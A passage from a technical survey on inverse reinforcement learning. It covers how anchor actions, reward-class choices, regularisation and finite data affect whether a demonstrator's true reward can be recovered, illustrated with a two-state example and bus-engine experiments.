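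The bound doesn't show that training recovers the true reward, because the log-policy reward and all the other equivalent rewards have a gap of exactly zero. Near-concavity doesn't exclude them. Knowing the reward of one action in every state would exclude them, but neither the training objective nor the proof of the bound uses that information.

The corollary's sample size is also suspicious, because the required number of demonstrations falls with the square of the width. For ε = 0.01, γ = 0.5 and 95% confidence, a network of about 550 units would need only one trajectory. The division by m is again the likely explanation. It makes the reward tiny for all weights within a bounded distance of their starting values, so all these rewards have nearly the same likelihood.

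The experiments tested imitation in four simulated robot tasks, with a single demonstration each, and did not compare the learned reward with the true one. The trained policies scored well, from 83% of the expert's total on Ant, a four-legged robot, to over 99% on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner. However, the reward network had two layers of 64 units, so the experiments did not test a very wide network. They also did not test the algorithm in the theorem, because the policy trained for ten episodes before each reward step.

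### Adding an anchor to the objective

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, put the missing information into the objective itself. Like IQ-Learn, their method trains Q instead of the reward, but in place of a penalty it uses a known payoff r₀(s) for an anchor action a₀ in every state. For λ = 1, training minimises the average over the demonstrator's decisions of

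−log π_Q(a|s) + 1[a = a₀] · (r₀(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a₀) V_Q(s′) − Q(s,a₀))².

Here π_Q is the softmax policy for Q, V_Q is its soft value, and 1[a = a₀] is 1 when the demonstrator took the anchor action and 0 otherwise. The expression in the large brackets is the Bellman error, the amount by which Q fails to satisfy the soft Bellman equation.

The first term is the ordinary likelihood, which fixes the differences in Q between actions in the same state but not their level.

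The anchor term fixes the level of Q in each state. Suppose the anchor in the two-state example is *switch*, with its correct payoffs of 0 in L and 2.773 in R. If we start from Q = log π, the likelihood is already at its maximum, but the anchor's Bellman error is 0.223 in L and 4.382 in R. Raising both Q-values in L by 3.219 and both in R by 5.991 makes the errors zero without changing the policy. The result is the true Q, which is the only Q that both maximises the likelihood and makes these errors zero.

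Kang and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the sum has the same solution. A single Q minimizes each term, so training doesn't have to trade one against the other. If the anchor is wrong, though, training would converge just as reliably to a wrong reward.

### Double-sampling bias

The Bellman error contains an average over next states, but a record shows only the one that actually followed. It is tempting to replace the average by the value of that state. The single value is correct on average, but its square is not. As Kang shows, the expected squared error from one sample is

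(Bellman error)² + γ² × the variance of V_Q(s′).

Suppose the anchor action leads with equal probability to two states with soft values of 3.219 and 5.991. With γ = 0.5 and the true Q, the Bellman error is zero, but the error on each sample is either 0.693 or −0.693, so the average squared error is 0.480. Training can reduce this average by moving the estimated values of the two states closer together than their true values, which moves the estimate away from the true Q. More data doesn't help, because the variance comes from the environment's random transitions.

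Sampling two independent next states from the same state and action would solve the problem, because the product of their errors has the right average. This is easy with a simulator but rarely possible with a fixed dataset, where a detailed state may never occur twice.

Kang and colleagues instead estimate the variance and subtract it. They train a second function ζ(s,a) to predict the soft value of the next state. The best prediction is the average, and its expected squared error is the variance. In the example, the best ζ is 4.605 and its squared error is 1.922. Multiplying by γ² gives 0.480, and subtracting this leaves the correct Bellman error of zero.

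The prediction also removes the need to estimate the transition probabilities, because once training is over, the reward is Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a).

### GLADIUS

The resulting algorithm, GLADIUS, repeats two steps on batches from the record:

1. Hold Q fixed and adjust ζ to predict the next state's soft value more accurately.
2. Hold ζ fixed and adjust Q to lower the negative log-likelihood plus the corrected Bellman error at the anchor action.

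The corrected objective subtracts the squared error of ζ, so the objective rises as ζ's prediction improves. The goal of training is therefore a saddle point, where Q minimises the objective and ζ maximises it. If transitions are deterministic, the variance is zero and ordinary gradient descent on Q is enough.

The Bellman error makes the objective non-convex in Q. To show that training still can't get stuck, Kang and colleagues use the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality. A loss g with minimum g* satisfies it if, for some constant c > 0,

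½‖∇g(θ)‖² ≥ c (g(θ) − g*) for all θ under consideration.

If the loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, its gradient can't be zero when the loss is above its minimum, so every stationary point is a global minimum. A function can satisfy the inequality without being convex, as x² + 3 sin²x does.

The PL inequality also bounds how fast gradient descent converges. Suppose the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Then a gradient step of size 1/L lowers the loss by at least ‖∇g‖²/(2L), which is at least (c/L)(g − g*) by the PL inequality. Each step therefore removes at least a fraction c/L of the remaining gap, g − g*.

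### The Jacobian condition

The loss depends on the network's weights only through the values of Q at the recorded states. Let 𝐉 be the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each of these states and each action, and one column for each weight. Its entries measure how much each weight affects each value. The gradient with respect to the weights is then 𝐉ᵀ times the gradient with respect to the values. Kang and colleagues assume that for some μ > 0,

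‖𝐉ᵀv‖² ≥ μ‖v‖² for every vector v.

The condition means that small changes in the weights can move the recorded values of Q in any direction, so if some change in the values would lower the loss, some change in the weights will too. A table of values satisfies it with μ = 1. Kang and colleagues show that sufficiently wide networks with smooth units satisfy it with high probability, so width again removes the places where training could get stuck.

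The loss, as a function of the Q-values, must also have no local minima that aren't global. The Bellman error has none, because raising every Q by 1 raises the discounted future value by only γ, and similar shifts in individual states can correct any pattern of errors. The negative log-likelihood has none either, because it is convex in Q. The sum of two functions that satisfy the PL inequality may not satisfy it, because their gradients can cancel, so Kang and colleagues prove the inequality for the sum separately.

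This condition causes a problem when no state occurs twice in the record. A model that can set every value independently can then also give every recorded action a probability arbitrarily close to 1, so the likelihood again has no finite maximum. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that training stays within a fixed distance of its starting point.

### How fast the error falls

Kang and colleagues assume that the network can represent the true Q exactly and that the objective separates the true Q from others clearly enough. With N recorded transitions and T training steps, they prove that the root-mean-square error in Q is of order

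N⁻¹ᐟ² + T⁻¹ᐟ⁴

when a constant that depends on the problem and the step sizes is large enough. Halving the part of the error that comes from limited data takes four times as much data. Halving the part that comes from limited training takes sixteen times as many steps. The gap in the training loss itself shrinks faster, like 1/T, and the slower rate comes from the step that carries the result over to new data.

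This bounds the distance to the true Q, and with an accurate ζ it also gives the true reward, so it is the only one of the three results that reaches the last conclusion on the list. The error is averaged over the demonstrator's behaviour, so the estimates may be poor in situations the demonstrator seldom encounters.

### The bus-engine experiments

Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on a simulated version of Rust's bus problem. Mileage runs from 1 to 20, maintenance costs 1 for each unit of mileage, and a new engine costs 5. If the manager keeps the engine, mileage rises by 1, 2, 3 or 4 units with equal probability. The discount factor is 0.95, and the data contain 100 decisions for each bus. The Q network had two hidden layers of ten units.

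The table shows the average percentage error of the estimated rewards, weighted by how often each situation occurs. Rust's method and that of Zeng and colleagues had the advantage of using the exact transition probabilities and the correct assumption that costs are linear. SAmQ, which groups similar states, ran out of memory on the largest data sets. Behavioural cloning fits Q using the likelihood alone.

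| Method | 50 buses | 1,000 buses | 5,000 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLADIUS | 3.44% | 0.52% | 0.12% |
| Rust's method | 3.62% | 0.71% | 0.40% |
| Zeng and colleagues' method | 3.62% | 0.64% | 0.43% |
| SAmQ | 4.92% | 1.55% | – |
| IQ-Learn | 114.13% | 112.98% | 119.18% |
| Behavioural cloning | 80.55% | 72.17% | 46.45% |

IQ-Learn and behavioural cloning make the errors that the theory predicts for methods in which a penalty or chance determines the level of Q in each state.

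GLADIUS also beat two methods that were given the transitions and the form of the reward, which is more surprising. Kang and colleagues explain that most decisions occur at mileages 1 to 5, where the neural network is very accurate. GLADIUS probably also had an advantage because Kang names replacement as the anchor action in this problem, so it would have been given the cost of a new engine, which the other two methods had to estimate. In the 1,000-bus run for which the paper lists individual estimates, replacements make up 43% of the test decisions. On maintenance decisions alone, the average error in that run is about 0.5% for GLADIUS and 1.2% for Rust's method, so the known cost doesn't directly account for the whole difference. It may also have helped indirectly by fixing the scale of the other costs.

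The ranking reverses at less common mileages. With 50 buses, the test data contained no case of an engine kept at mileage 10. The true maintenance cost at that mileage is 10. GLADIUS estimated it at 13.68, while Rust's method, which assumes that cost is linear in mileage, estimated it at 9.65.

A second experiment added as many as 100 irrelevant variables to the state, without labelling them as irrelevant. With data from 1,000 buses, GLADIUS's error rose from 1.24% with two irrelevant variables to 11.35% with 100, which gives about 10¹³⁰ possible states. IQ-Learn and behavioural cloning had errors of around 300% with 100 variables.

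Training worked reasonably well in these cases, but the convergence theorem doesn't explain why. Its Jacobian condition requires at least as many weights as recorded values of Q. If each variable is a single input, the network in the largest case has about 1,150 weights. The training data contain some 80,000 states, nearly all different, with two actions each, so there are about 160,000 values of Q. The network therefore has less than a hundredth of the weights the condition requires.

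Kang and colleagues also compared the methods as imitators on three standard control tasks. They expected behavioural cloning to win, because copying a policy doesn't require the right levels of Q. It did have the best average in most of the comparisons that weren't tied, but GLADIUS was ahead on a simulated lunar landing with one or three demonstrations, and most differences were small compared with the variation between episodes. On the bus problem, the same two methods differ greatly in how well they recover the reward, so a good imitation score is poor evidence that the reward is right.

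### Which assumptions can be checked

All three results assume that the demonstrator follows the softmax rule. The table lists their other main assumptions.

| Assumption | Needed by | Can a practitioner check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The current policy can run in the environment or an accurate simulator | Zeng and colleagues (2022), Zhang and colleagues | Yes |
| Long-run behaviour settles down quickly under every policy | Zeng and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues | In small, known environments |
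| The reward varies smoothly with its parameters | Zeng and colleagues | Yes, from the design of the model |
| The soft action values are accurate in every round | Zeng and colleagues | In small environments, by solving for them exactly |
| The reward is linear in its parameters | Zeng and colleagues, for a global maximum | Yes, from the design of the model |
| The network is wide enough | Zhang and colleagues | No. The width is known, but the theorem gives no usable threshold |
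| Q functions that are close on average have soft values that are close on average | Zhang and colleagues | Not in general |
| The anchor payoffs are correct | Kang and colleagues | Only with outside evidence, such as prices |
| The demonstrator takes the anchor action often enough to learn from | Kang and colleagues | Yes, by counting |
| The network can represent the true Q | Kang and colleagues | No, though a poor fit can count against it |
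| The weights can move the recorded values of Q in any direction | Kang and colleagues | Partly. Too few weights rule it out, and the Jacobian can be computed at points along the training path |
| Training stays within a fixed distance of its start | Kang and colleagues | Only for the steps already taken |

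## How expressive the reward model should be

The fourth premise is that the reward model can express the true reward. At best, gradient training finds a reward with the highest likelihood in the class the observer chose, such as tables, weighted sums of features or neural networks. If no reward in that class reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour, even perfect training on unlimited data will return a wrong reward.

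Using the largest available class of reward models as a remedy also brings in more rewards that are equivalent to the true one, and likelihood training can't distinguish between them.

### Two demands on the class

The reward class must contain the true reward or an equivalent one for the model to get the behaviour right. Recovering the reward itself requires a class that contains the true reward and none of its equivalents, except perhaps those that differ from it by a constant. Once the class contains the true reward, adding more rewards can't improve the fit and may add equivalents.

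A universal approximator, such as a large enough neural network, can come as close as we like to any function. If its inputs are the state and the action, it meets the first demand but not the second.

We compare three classes on the two-state example, using data in which the demonstrator visits L and R at their long-run frequencies of 20% and 80%. The loss is the average negative log-likelihood per decision, in nats (natural-log units).

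| Class of rewards | Free numbers | Loss | What the fit determines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for each state | 2 | 0.500 | The true reward, up to a constant |
| One reward for each state and action | 4 | 0.500 | Only the policy; two dimensions of the reward stay open |
| A reward θ for staying, in either state | 1 | 0.627 | θ = 0.754, which matches neither the reward nor the policy |

No model that is given only the current state can achieve an expected loss below 0.500, the entropy of the demonstrator's own choices. An observer can estimate this floor by fitting a flexible policy directly to the actions, without a reward, and measuring its loss on new data. If the reward class is too small, the reward model's loss will be higher than the policy's. This comparison won't detect a class that is too large, since the second row fits just as well as the first.

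A perfect fit also does not show that the class contains the true reward, because the feature "this action leads to R" from an earlier section fits just as well.

### When the class is too small

The third class treats L and R alike, so both have the same soft value and the model stays with probability exp(θ)/(1 + exp(θ)) in either state. The demonstrator stays with probability 0.2 when in L and 0.8 when in R. It makes 20% of its decisions in L and 80% in R, so it stays in 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of them. The likelihood is highest when the model also stays 68% of the time, which requires θ = log(0.68/0.32) ≈ 0.754.

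An observer would conclude that the demonstrator likes staying put, when it actually likes R. The model also predicts that the demonstrator will spend half its time in each state in the long run, but the demonstrator spends 80% of its time in R.

There is a general rule for where maximum likelihood ends up in such cases. With unlimited data, the best reward in the class minimises

Σ d(s) KL(π(·|s), π_r(·|s)), summing over states s,

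where d(s) is the share of the recorded decisions made in s, π is the demonstrator's policy, π_r is the softmax policy for r, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the example the smallest attainable value is about 0.13 nats, which accounts for the gap between 0.627 and 0.500. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the corresponding result for whole trajectories in problems with a fixed number of steps. The amount by which a reward's loss exceeds the best in its class is proportional to the amount by which its divergence from the demonstrator exceeds the smallest in the class. So training finds the nearest policy, and nothing in the result requires the reward behind that policy to be close to the true one.

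The weights d(s) make no difference if a reward in the class reproduces the policy exactly. If none does, fitting some states better means fitting others worse, and the result depends on which states the data come from.

| Recorded decisions | Share made in R | Share of stays | Fitted θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decisions only, starting in L | 0% | 20% | −1.386 |
| Discounted trajectories starting in L | 40% | 44% | −0.241 |
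| Long-run frequencies | 80% | 68% | 0.754 |
| First decisions only, starting in R | 100% | 80% | 1.386 |

The demonstrator is the same in all four rows, yet it appears to dislike staying in two of them and to like it in the others. (A later section looks at a similar problem in direct preference optimisation, when a language model is too limited to fit the human comparisons it learns from.)

Fitting the reward by least squares instead of maximum likelihood gives a different wrong answer. EconIRL's *Reward Projection and Feature Rank* describes using an anchor to recover how much more each action earns than the anchor action, then fitting the features to these differences by weighted least squares. With the correct anchor payoffs, staying and switching earn the same in each state of the example, so least squares gives θ = 0 whatever the weights. This estimate is correct about staying, but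 the resulting model chooses at random. Least squares approximates the reward and maximum likelihood approximates the behaviour, so they agree only when the reward class is adequate.

If the observer wrongly assumes that switching earns nothing, the recovered rewards for staying are −0.924 in L and 0.924 in R. Least squares then gives 0.554 with the long-run weights and zero with equal weights. EconIRL warns that such a fit may be accurate for common choices but fail in a new environment where other choices are common.

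### The value function and the dynamics

To predict behaviour, the observer needs the soft action values, Q, as well as the reward, and Q can be more complicated than the reward. In the bus-engine problem, maintenance costs rise linearly with mileage. The value of keeping an engine isn't linear in mileage, because at high mileages the manager will probably replace the engine soon whatever the exact reading. A linear model can therefore represent the reward exactly but not Q. Kang and colleagues train Q, so their theorem assumes that the network can represent the true Q. Methods that model the reward instead have to compute Q from it, which requires the transition probabilities.

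Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, show that a correct reward class may help little without this further information. They construct a family of problems with only two decisions each, all with the same reward, and give the learner a class containing only that reward. The learner can also try out policies and ask the expert what it would do in the states that come up. Even so, any algorithm needs a number of rounds proportional to the number of states divided by ε to come within ε of the expert's total reward. The learner knows from the reward which states are good but not which actions lead to them, so it has to learn those actions state by state.

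The result changes if the learner has a class that contains the expert's action-value function, which does encode where actions lead. Viano and colleagues give an algorithm that asks the expert questions, and the number it needs grows with the logarithm of the size of that class and doesn't depend on the number of states. A learner that has only recorded trajectories, and can't ask questions, may again need a number of trajectories proportional to the number of states, even if its class contains just two value functions.

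These theorems concern matching the expert's return, which is easier than recovering its reward. They also allow the expert to choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, which can make its policy far more complicated than its value function. But a softmax demonstrator's policy follows directly from its soft Q-function, so a class that can represent one can represent the other.

Sometimes a reward model fails to explain behaviour because it leaves out a constraint. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes an experiment with an expert who had to respect limits on its behaviour. When the observer ignored these limits and tried to explain the behaviour by a reward alone, the fitted policy stayed far from the expert's. According to the paper, no reward in the class could reproduce the expert's behaviour without the limits.

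For imitation, a graded measure may be more useful than a yes-or-no test of whether the policy class contains the expert. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) measures how close the learner's policy class can come to the greatest possible improvement on the learner's current policy, averaged over the states the expert visits. One version of this measure has to cover every reward in the reward class, so a more expressive reward class can make the requirement on the policies harder to meet.

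### Rewards that depend on more than the current state

So far the reward has been a function of the current state and action, which makes it Markov. If the demonstrator cares about something the recorded state leaves out, even a table with a separate reward for every state and action can't represent the demonstrator's reward.

Suppose the demonstrator gets a reward of 2.773 for being in R on odd-numbered steps and in L on even-numbered steps. At each decision, it has an 80% chance of choosing the state that will be rewarded next. An observer who records only L and R will see it switch 68% of the time from either state. The best table of rewards reproduces this 68% rate, with a loss of 0.627, and the observer would naturally conclude that the demonstrator enjoys switching. Under the best state-only reward, the demonstrator is indifferent between L and R, and the loss is 0.693.

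Adding "odd" or "even" to the state makes the reward Markov again and lowers the attainable loss to 0.500. The same method works for any finite piece of history, such as whether a courier has already picked up the parcel. Expanding the state this way meets the first demand but makes the second harder to meet, because there are now four states and a free table leaves four soft values undetermined instead of two.

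*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an overview of research on when learned rewards are reliable, points out that Markov rewards can't express every reasonable preference. It mentions multi-objective methods and temporal logic as alternatives.

A reward function may be unable to represent the preferences of an agent with several objectives. Suppose an agent serves two people and wants to maximise the smaller of their expected benefits. Always serving the first gives them 1 and 0, and always serving the second gives them 0 and 1. Tossing a fair coin to decide gives each an expected 0.5, so the agent strictly prefers the coin. Under any reward function, even one that depends on the whole history, the coin's expected total reward is the average of the other two totals, so it can't exceed both. An observer who assumes a softmax demonstrator will still fit the behaviour perfectly,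 because the entropy bonus explains the coin toss, but the fitted reward will wrongly imply that the agent doesn't care whom it serves.

### Can architecture or regularisation identify the reward?

The structure of a large network, or a penalty that favours simple rewards, will select a particular reward, but it may not be the true one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the results of several neural methods depend on how they parameterise the reward.

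The inputs to the network matter more than its size. A network that receives only the state can't represent a reward that differs between actions, however many layers it has. Using one is equivalent to making the state-only assumption from an earlier section, and it identifies the reward under the same conditions. If we add the action as an input, the network can again represent the whole family of equivalent rewards.

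Penalties instead leave the class unchanged and rank the rewards in it. Suppose we fit a free table to the two-state demonstrator and then choose the reward with the smallest penalty among all those that fit perfectly.

| Penalty | L, stay | L, switch | R, stay | R, switch | V(R) − V(L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | −0.832 | 0.277 | 0.832 | −0.277 | 0.555 |
| Sum of absolute values | −0.924 | 0 | 0.924 | 0 | 0.924 |
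| Differences between actions in the same state | 0 | 0 | 2.773 | 2.773 | 2.773 |

The last penalty doesn't determine the constant, so we set it to match the true reward. The last row is right because the true reward happens to be the same for both actions. If the true reward were the one in the second row, the demonstrator would behave identically, but the second penalty would recover the reward instead of the last.

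The sum of absolute values is a popular penalty because it favours sparse rewards, with most entries equal to zero. In the 2023 experiments on constrained problems, bounding this sum brought the fitted rewards much closer to the expert's than another bound did. According to the paper, this is likely because the bound induces sparsity, which suited the expert's true reward. Sparsity alone doesn't identify the true reward in the two-state example, where exactly six of the equivalent rewards have only two non-zero entries. The true reward is one of the six, but the penalty selects another because its entries are smaller.

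Preferring rewards that change rarely over time has the same limitation. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, consider agents whose rewards may change from step to step, which means even more rewards fit the same behaviour. They look for the sequence of rewards that explains the behaviour with the fewest changes. Their algorithm starts at the final step and works backwards, extending each interval for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour in it, and they prove that this finds the minimum in polynomial time. A second method looks for rewards built from as few features as possible.

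Choosing the reward with the fewest changes is sensible if preferences really do change rarely, but it can select the wrong reward. In the earlier example, the two-state demonstrator has a deadline and also receives 2.773 for finishing in R. The method assumes that the final state has no value, so it has to include the 2.773 in the final step's reward. The true reward then changes once, while the log-policy reward never changes, so the rule selects the log-policy reward.

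A clearer approach is to separate the two demands. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* first fits the policy, using a classifier as flexible as the data allow. It then imposes an explicit condition on the reward,

Σ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s), summing over actions a, in every state s,

where the observer chooses the weights μ, which add up to one, and the averages g. An anchor action is the special case in which μ puts all its weight on one action. The paper proves that exactly one equivalent reward satisfies the condition, and finds it by solving a linear equation for the value of following μ. The flexibility of the policy model no longer affects which equivalent reward the method returns.

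The condition still has to hold for the true reward. If we require the two rewards in each state of the example to average zero, we get 0.693 for heading to R and −0.693 for heading to L, which is the log-policy reward plus a constant. A second data set may offer a better option if it records outcomes under the same behaviour, such as how patients fared under their usual care. The observer can then set μ to the observed policy and g to the average outcome in each state. For the two-state demonstrator, those averages would be 0 and 2.773, and the additional information from the outcomes would let the method return the true reward.

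Where no such information exists, an observer can at least state the convention for choosing among equivalent rewards. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines its target as a least-squares representative of the equivalent rewards, so it is clear what the estimate will approach with more data. The weights of a neural model are never a suitable target, because many settings of the weights give the same reward function.

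### Linear and neural rewards on the same tasks

Early comparisons show why researchers moved to neural rewards. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared a linear reward, a network with two hidden layers and a Gaussian process (a method that assumes similar inputs have similar rewards). In the demonstrations, 30% of the actions were random. One task was Objectworld, a grid where a cell's reward depends on whether it is close to objects of particular colours. The linear model captured this reward poorly. The Gaussian process learned it from few demonstrations, and the network matched it when given more.

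Their second task, Binaryworld, was harder. Each cell is red or blue, and its reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells in its neighbourhood are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. If the colours are equally likely and the rewards are 1 and −1, we calculate that the best linear function of the nine colours explains only about 5% of the variance in the reward. The network learned the pattern well, but the Gaussian process did poorly because neighbourhoods that differ in one cell can have opposite rewards.

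In both tasks, the main measure was how much true reward the learned policy lost, including on new maps. The network received only state features, so its success doesn't show that a network with unrestricted action inputs would recover a reward.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, Li and Burdick (2017) found a drawback of flexible models when they trained a five-layer network on a small Objectworld. The likelihood kept rising, but the correlation between the learned and true rewards peaked and then fell to a lower, stable level. They attributed this to overfitting and suggested stopping early. Outside a simulation, however, the true reward is unknown, so the correlation can't be used to decide when to stop. Likelihood on held-out data can show when the policy starts to overfit, but it can't detect movement between equivalent rewards.

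In the more recent bus-engine experiments by Kang and colleagues, GLADIUS recovered the rewards far more accurately than a network of the same size trained on likelihood alone. The architecture was expressive enough in both cases, so the improvement came from the anchor.

Their estimates by mileage also show the benefit of a correct restriction. In a run with 1,000 buses, 7,994 of the test decisions to keep an engine were at mileage 1, one was at mileage 8, and none were at 9 or 10.

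| Mileage | True reward for keeping the engine | Rust's linear model | GLADIUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1.012 | −1.000 |
| 5 | −5 | −5.058 | −4.966 |
| 8 | −8 | −8.093 | −7.633 |
| 10 | −10 | −10.117 | −9.361 |

The linear model has one slope to estimate, so its error is about 1.2% at every mileage, including those with no data. The network is more accurate at mileage 1 but off by 6.4% at mileage 10. However, the linear formula was correct in this experiment, which didn't test a linear model with the wrong features. Such a model would also carry its error to every mileage.

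## Finite data and changed environments

The identifiability theorems assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. Real data give only an estimate of the policy, and small errors in that estimate can cause large errors in the inferred reward. People also usually want a reward to predict behaviour in a new environment, which can expose mistakes that no amount of data from the old one would reveal.

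### How errors in the policy become errors in the reward

Every reward that fits a softmax policy contains the term λ log π(a|s), and the logarithm is very steep near zero. If the demonstrator takes an action with probability p and the record contains n visits to the state, the standard error of the estimated log p is roughly √((1 − p)/(np)). With 100 visits, the standard error is 0.05 for p = 0.8, 0.2 for p = 0.2 and about 1 for p = 0.01.

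An action with p = 0.01 also has a 37% chance of never occurring in those 100 visits, and then its estimated log probability is minus infinity. An observer can avoid this by imposing a minimum probability, but then the minimum determines the estimated reward. The true log probability is −4.6, while a minimum of 0.001 gives −6.9 and a minimum of 0.0001 gives −9.2.

Calculating the reward from the policy can enlarge the error further. Suppose the observer of the two-state demonstrator correctly assumes that the reward depends only on the state. The reward gap between R and L is then the log-odds of choosing R divided by γ = 0.5, which doubles any error in the log-odds. After 100 decisions, the estimated gap is 2.773, with a standard error of about 0.5. If the demonstrator chose R only 75 times, the estimate would be 2.197.

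Strong preferences are especially hard to measure, because only the demonstrator's mistakes show how strong they are. If the gap were 20, the demonstrator would make about one mistake in 22,000 decisions.

States that don't appear in the data contribute nothing to the likelihood, so likelihood training can't correct a wrong reward there. Any estimate for such a state comes from the model's assumptions about how rewards vary between states. This is why GLADIUS did badly in the bus-engine experiment at mileages where managers almost never kept the engine.

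Combining two demonstrators can also amplify noise. Suppose a second agent has the same reward as the two-state demonstrator but a discount factor of 0.49 instead of 0.5. It heads for R 79.6% of the time, compared with 80% for the first agent, and the observer has to infer the reward gap from this difference. If the observer estimates the second frequency as 79.1%, the inferred gap is 5.53, twice the true value, and if the estimate is 80%, the inferred gap is zero. If the second agent's discount factor were 0, an error of half a percentage point would change the inferred gap only from 2.773 to 2.733.

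### Which distance a guarantee bounds

Several recent theorems show how quickly estimates improve with more data, but they measure error in different ways.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025) covers a single long record of N decisions. It estimates the policy by penalised maximum likelihood, then calculates a reward by least squares. The theorem assumes that the demonstrator's behaviour soon stops depending on where it started, and that every policy in the model class gives each action a probability of at least α. If the class has a fixed number of parameters and contains the demonstrator's policy, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between that policy and the estimated one falls like 1/N, apart from logarithmic factors. The squared distance between the estimated reward and the least-squares representative of the equivalent rewards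 falls at the same rate.

The reward bound grows only with log(1/α), even though log π is unstable for rare actions, because the bound weights each error by how often the demonstrator takes the action. For an action with probability p, the squared error of log p is about (1 − p)/(np). Multiplying by p leaves (1 − p)/n, so a rare action contributes hardly more than a common one. The estimate for a rare action may therefore still be poor, which matters if a new environment makes that action common.

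Convergence is slower if the policy can be any smooth function of a continuous state. With d state dimensions and soft action values that have roughly k derivatives, the squared reward error falls like N^(−2k/(2k+d)), and a lower bound shows that no estimator can beat this rate by more than logarithmic factors. For k = 2, halving the squared error takes about three times as much data in two dimensions and eleven times as much in ten. These rates also assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities, which are needed to do the least-squares calculation exactly. The paper analyses the extra errors from estimating them separately.

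The larger problem is that more data brings the estimate closer to the least-squares representative, not to the true reward. In the two-state example, we calculate that being in R is worth only 0.555 more than being in L under this representative.

In *Fast Rates* (May 2026), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour instead consider n separate trajectories and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Their bound on the excess loss shrinks like 1/n, whereas earlier bounds for such methods shrank like 1/√n. The rate improves because the loss is nearly quadratic near its minimum, so when sampling noise moves the fitted weights by order 1/√n, the loss rises only by order 1/n.

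The theorem bounds two quantities. The first is the amount by which the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's distribution of trajectories and the fitted model's exceeds the minimum that the reward class allows. The second is the squared error in the weights, with each direction multiplied by the curvature of the loss. For deterministic transitions, a correct model and a temperature of 1, classical theory puts this error at about d/n for d features and n trajectories, which is 0.01 for ten features and 1,000 trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a matching lower bound for this case, up to logarithmic factors.

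An error of 0.01 in this measure can still be a large error in the reward. A weight could be wrong by 1 in a direction with curvature 0.01, or by 10 in one with curvature 0.0001. Errors along a shaping direction don't count at all, because the curvature there is zero. This weighting by curvature helps explain why the theorem holds even if the demonstrator doesn't visit every state. The proof assumes that the features exclude all such flat directions, but it extends to rewards modulo shaping if they don't.

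The bound for GLADIUS, by contrast, concerns the distance to the true soft action values, but it requires a correct anchor.

### A test with an impatient agent

Changing the environment can separate equivalent rewards, which more data from the original environment can't do. Suppose an agent has the two-state demonstrator's reward but ignores the future (γ = 0). Each candidate reward predicts how often the agent will end in R. The four candidates in the table are the true reward, the log-policy reward, the reward inferred by wrongly assuming that switching earns nothing, and the reward that gradient ascent reaches from zero.

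| Reward | V(R) − V(L) at γ = 0.5 | Ends in R, γ = 0.5 | Ends in R, γ = 0 | Ends in R, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2.773 | 80% | 50% | 92.4% |
| Log-policy | 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong anchor | 0.924 | 80% | 71.6% | 85.3% |
| Trained from zero | 0.555 | 80% | 75.2% | 83.3% |

All the predictions follow from one formula. For these four rewards, the log-odds in favour of R at a new discount factor γ′ are

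log 4 + (γ′ − 0.5)(V(R) − V(L)).

The data determine the first term. The second term depends on how much of the preference for R comes from future value under the candidate, which the data do not determine. This second term is zero when γ′ = 0.5.

Matching the demonstrator in the original environment is therefore no evidence that the observer has found the true reward rather than one of the other three.

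One hundred decisions by the impatient agent would be much more informative, provided that it has the same reward. It would choose R about 50 times under the true reward, with a standard error of 5, compared with 72, 75 and 80 times under the other rewards.

### When an incomplete reward still transfers

Rewards that fit the same behaviour differ by shaping terms. If the observer has watched demonstrators in several environments, the reward remains ambiguous only up to terms that count as shaping in all of them. Rolland and colleagues' rank condition for transfer holds exactly when all these terms also count as shaping in the new environment. In that case, watching another demonstrator there would reveal nothing more about the reward.

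The two-state test fails this condition. At γ = 0, a term is harmless only if it adds the same amount to both actions in a state. Shaping terms for γ = 0.5 depend on which state an action leads to, so they generally add different amounts to the two actions.

Observing behaviour under two discount factors can be enough to predict behaviour under any third in the same environment, even if the reward isn't fully identifiable. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments where the transition matrix of at least one action commutes with those of all the others, meaning that taking this action before or after any other has the same effect. An action that leaves the agent where it is always has this property. The condition isn't necessary, since the result also held in a grid world where walls prevent the moves from commuting exactly.

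They also tested transfer in their model of a firm's investment decisions, observing firms whose productivity shocks had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. These observations didn't identify an unrestricted reward, but the rank condition held for a third environment with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the fitted reward predicted the firm's behaviour there. Although the third environment was much more volatile, the remaining ambiguity in the reward didn't affect behaviour in it.

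Many applications don't need exact transfer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a reward recovered from a single environment transfers approximately to environments with sufficiently similar transition probabilities. We can see this in the two-state example by giving each action some chance of having the opposite of its original effect. The table shows how often the demonstrator would choose the action that originally led to R.

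| Chance that an action does the opposite | True reward | Log-policy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
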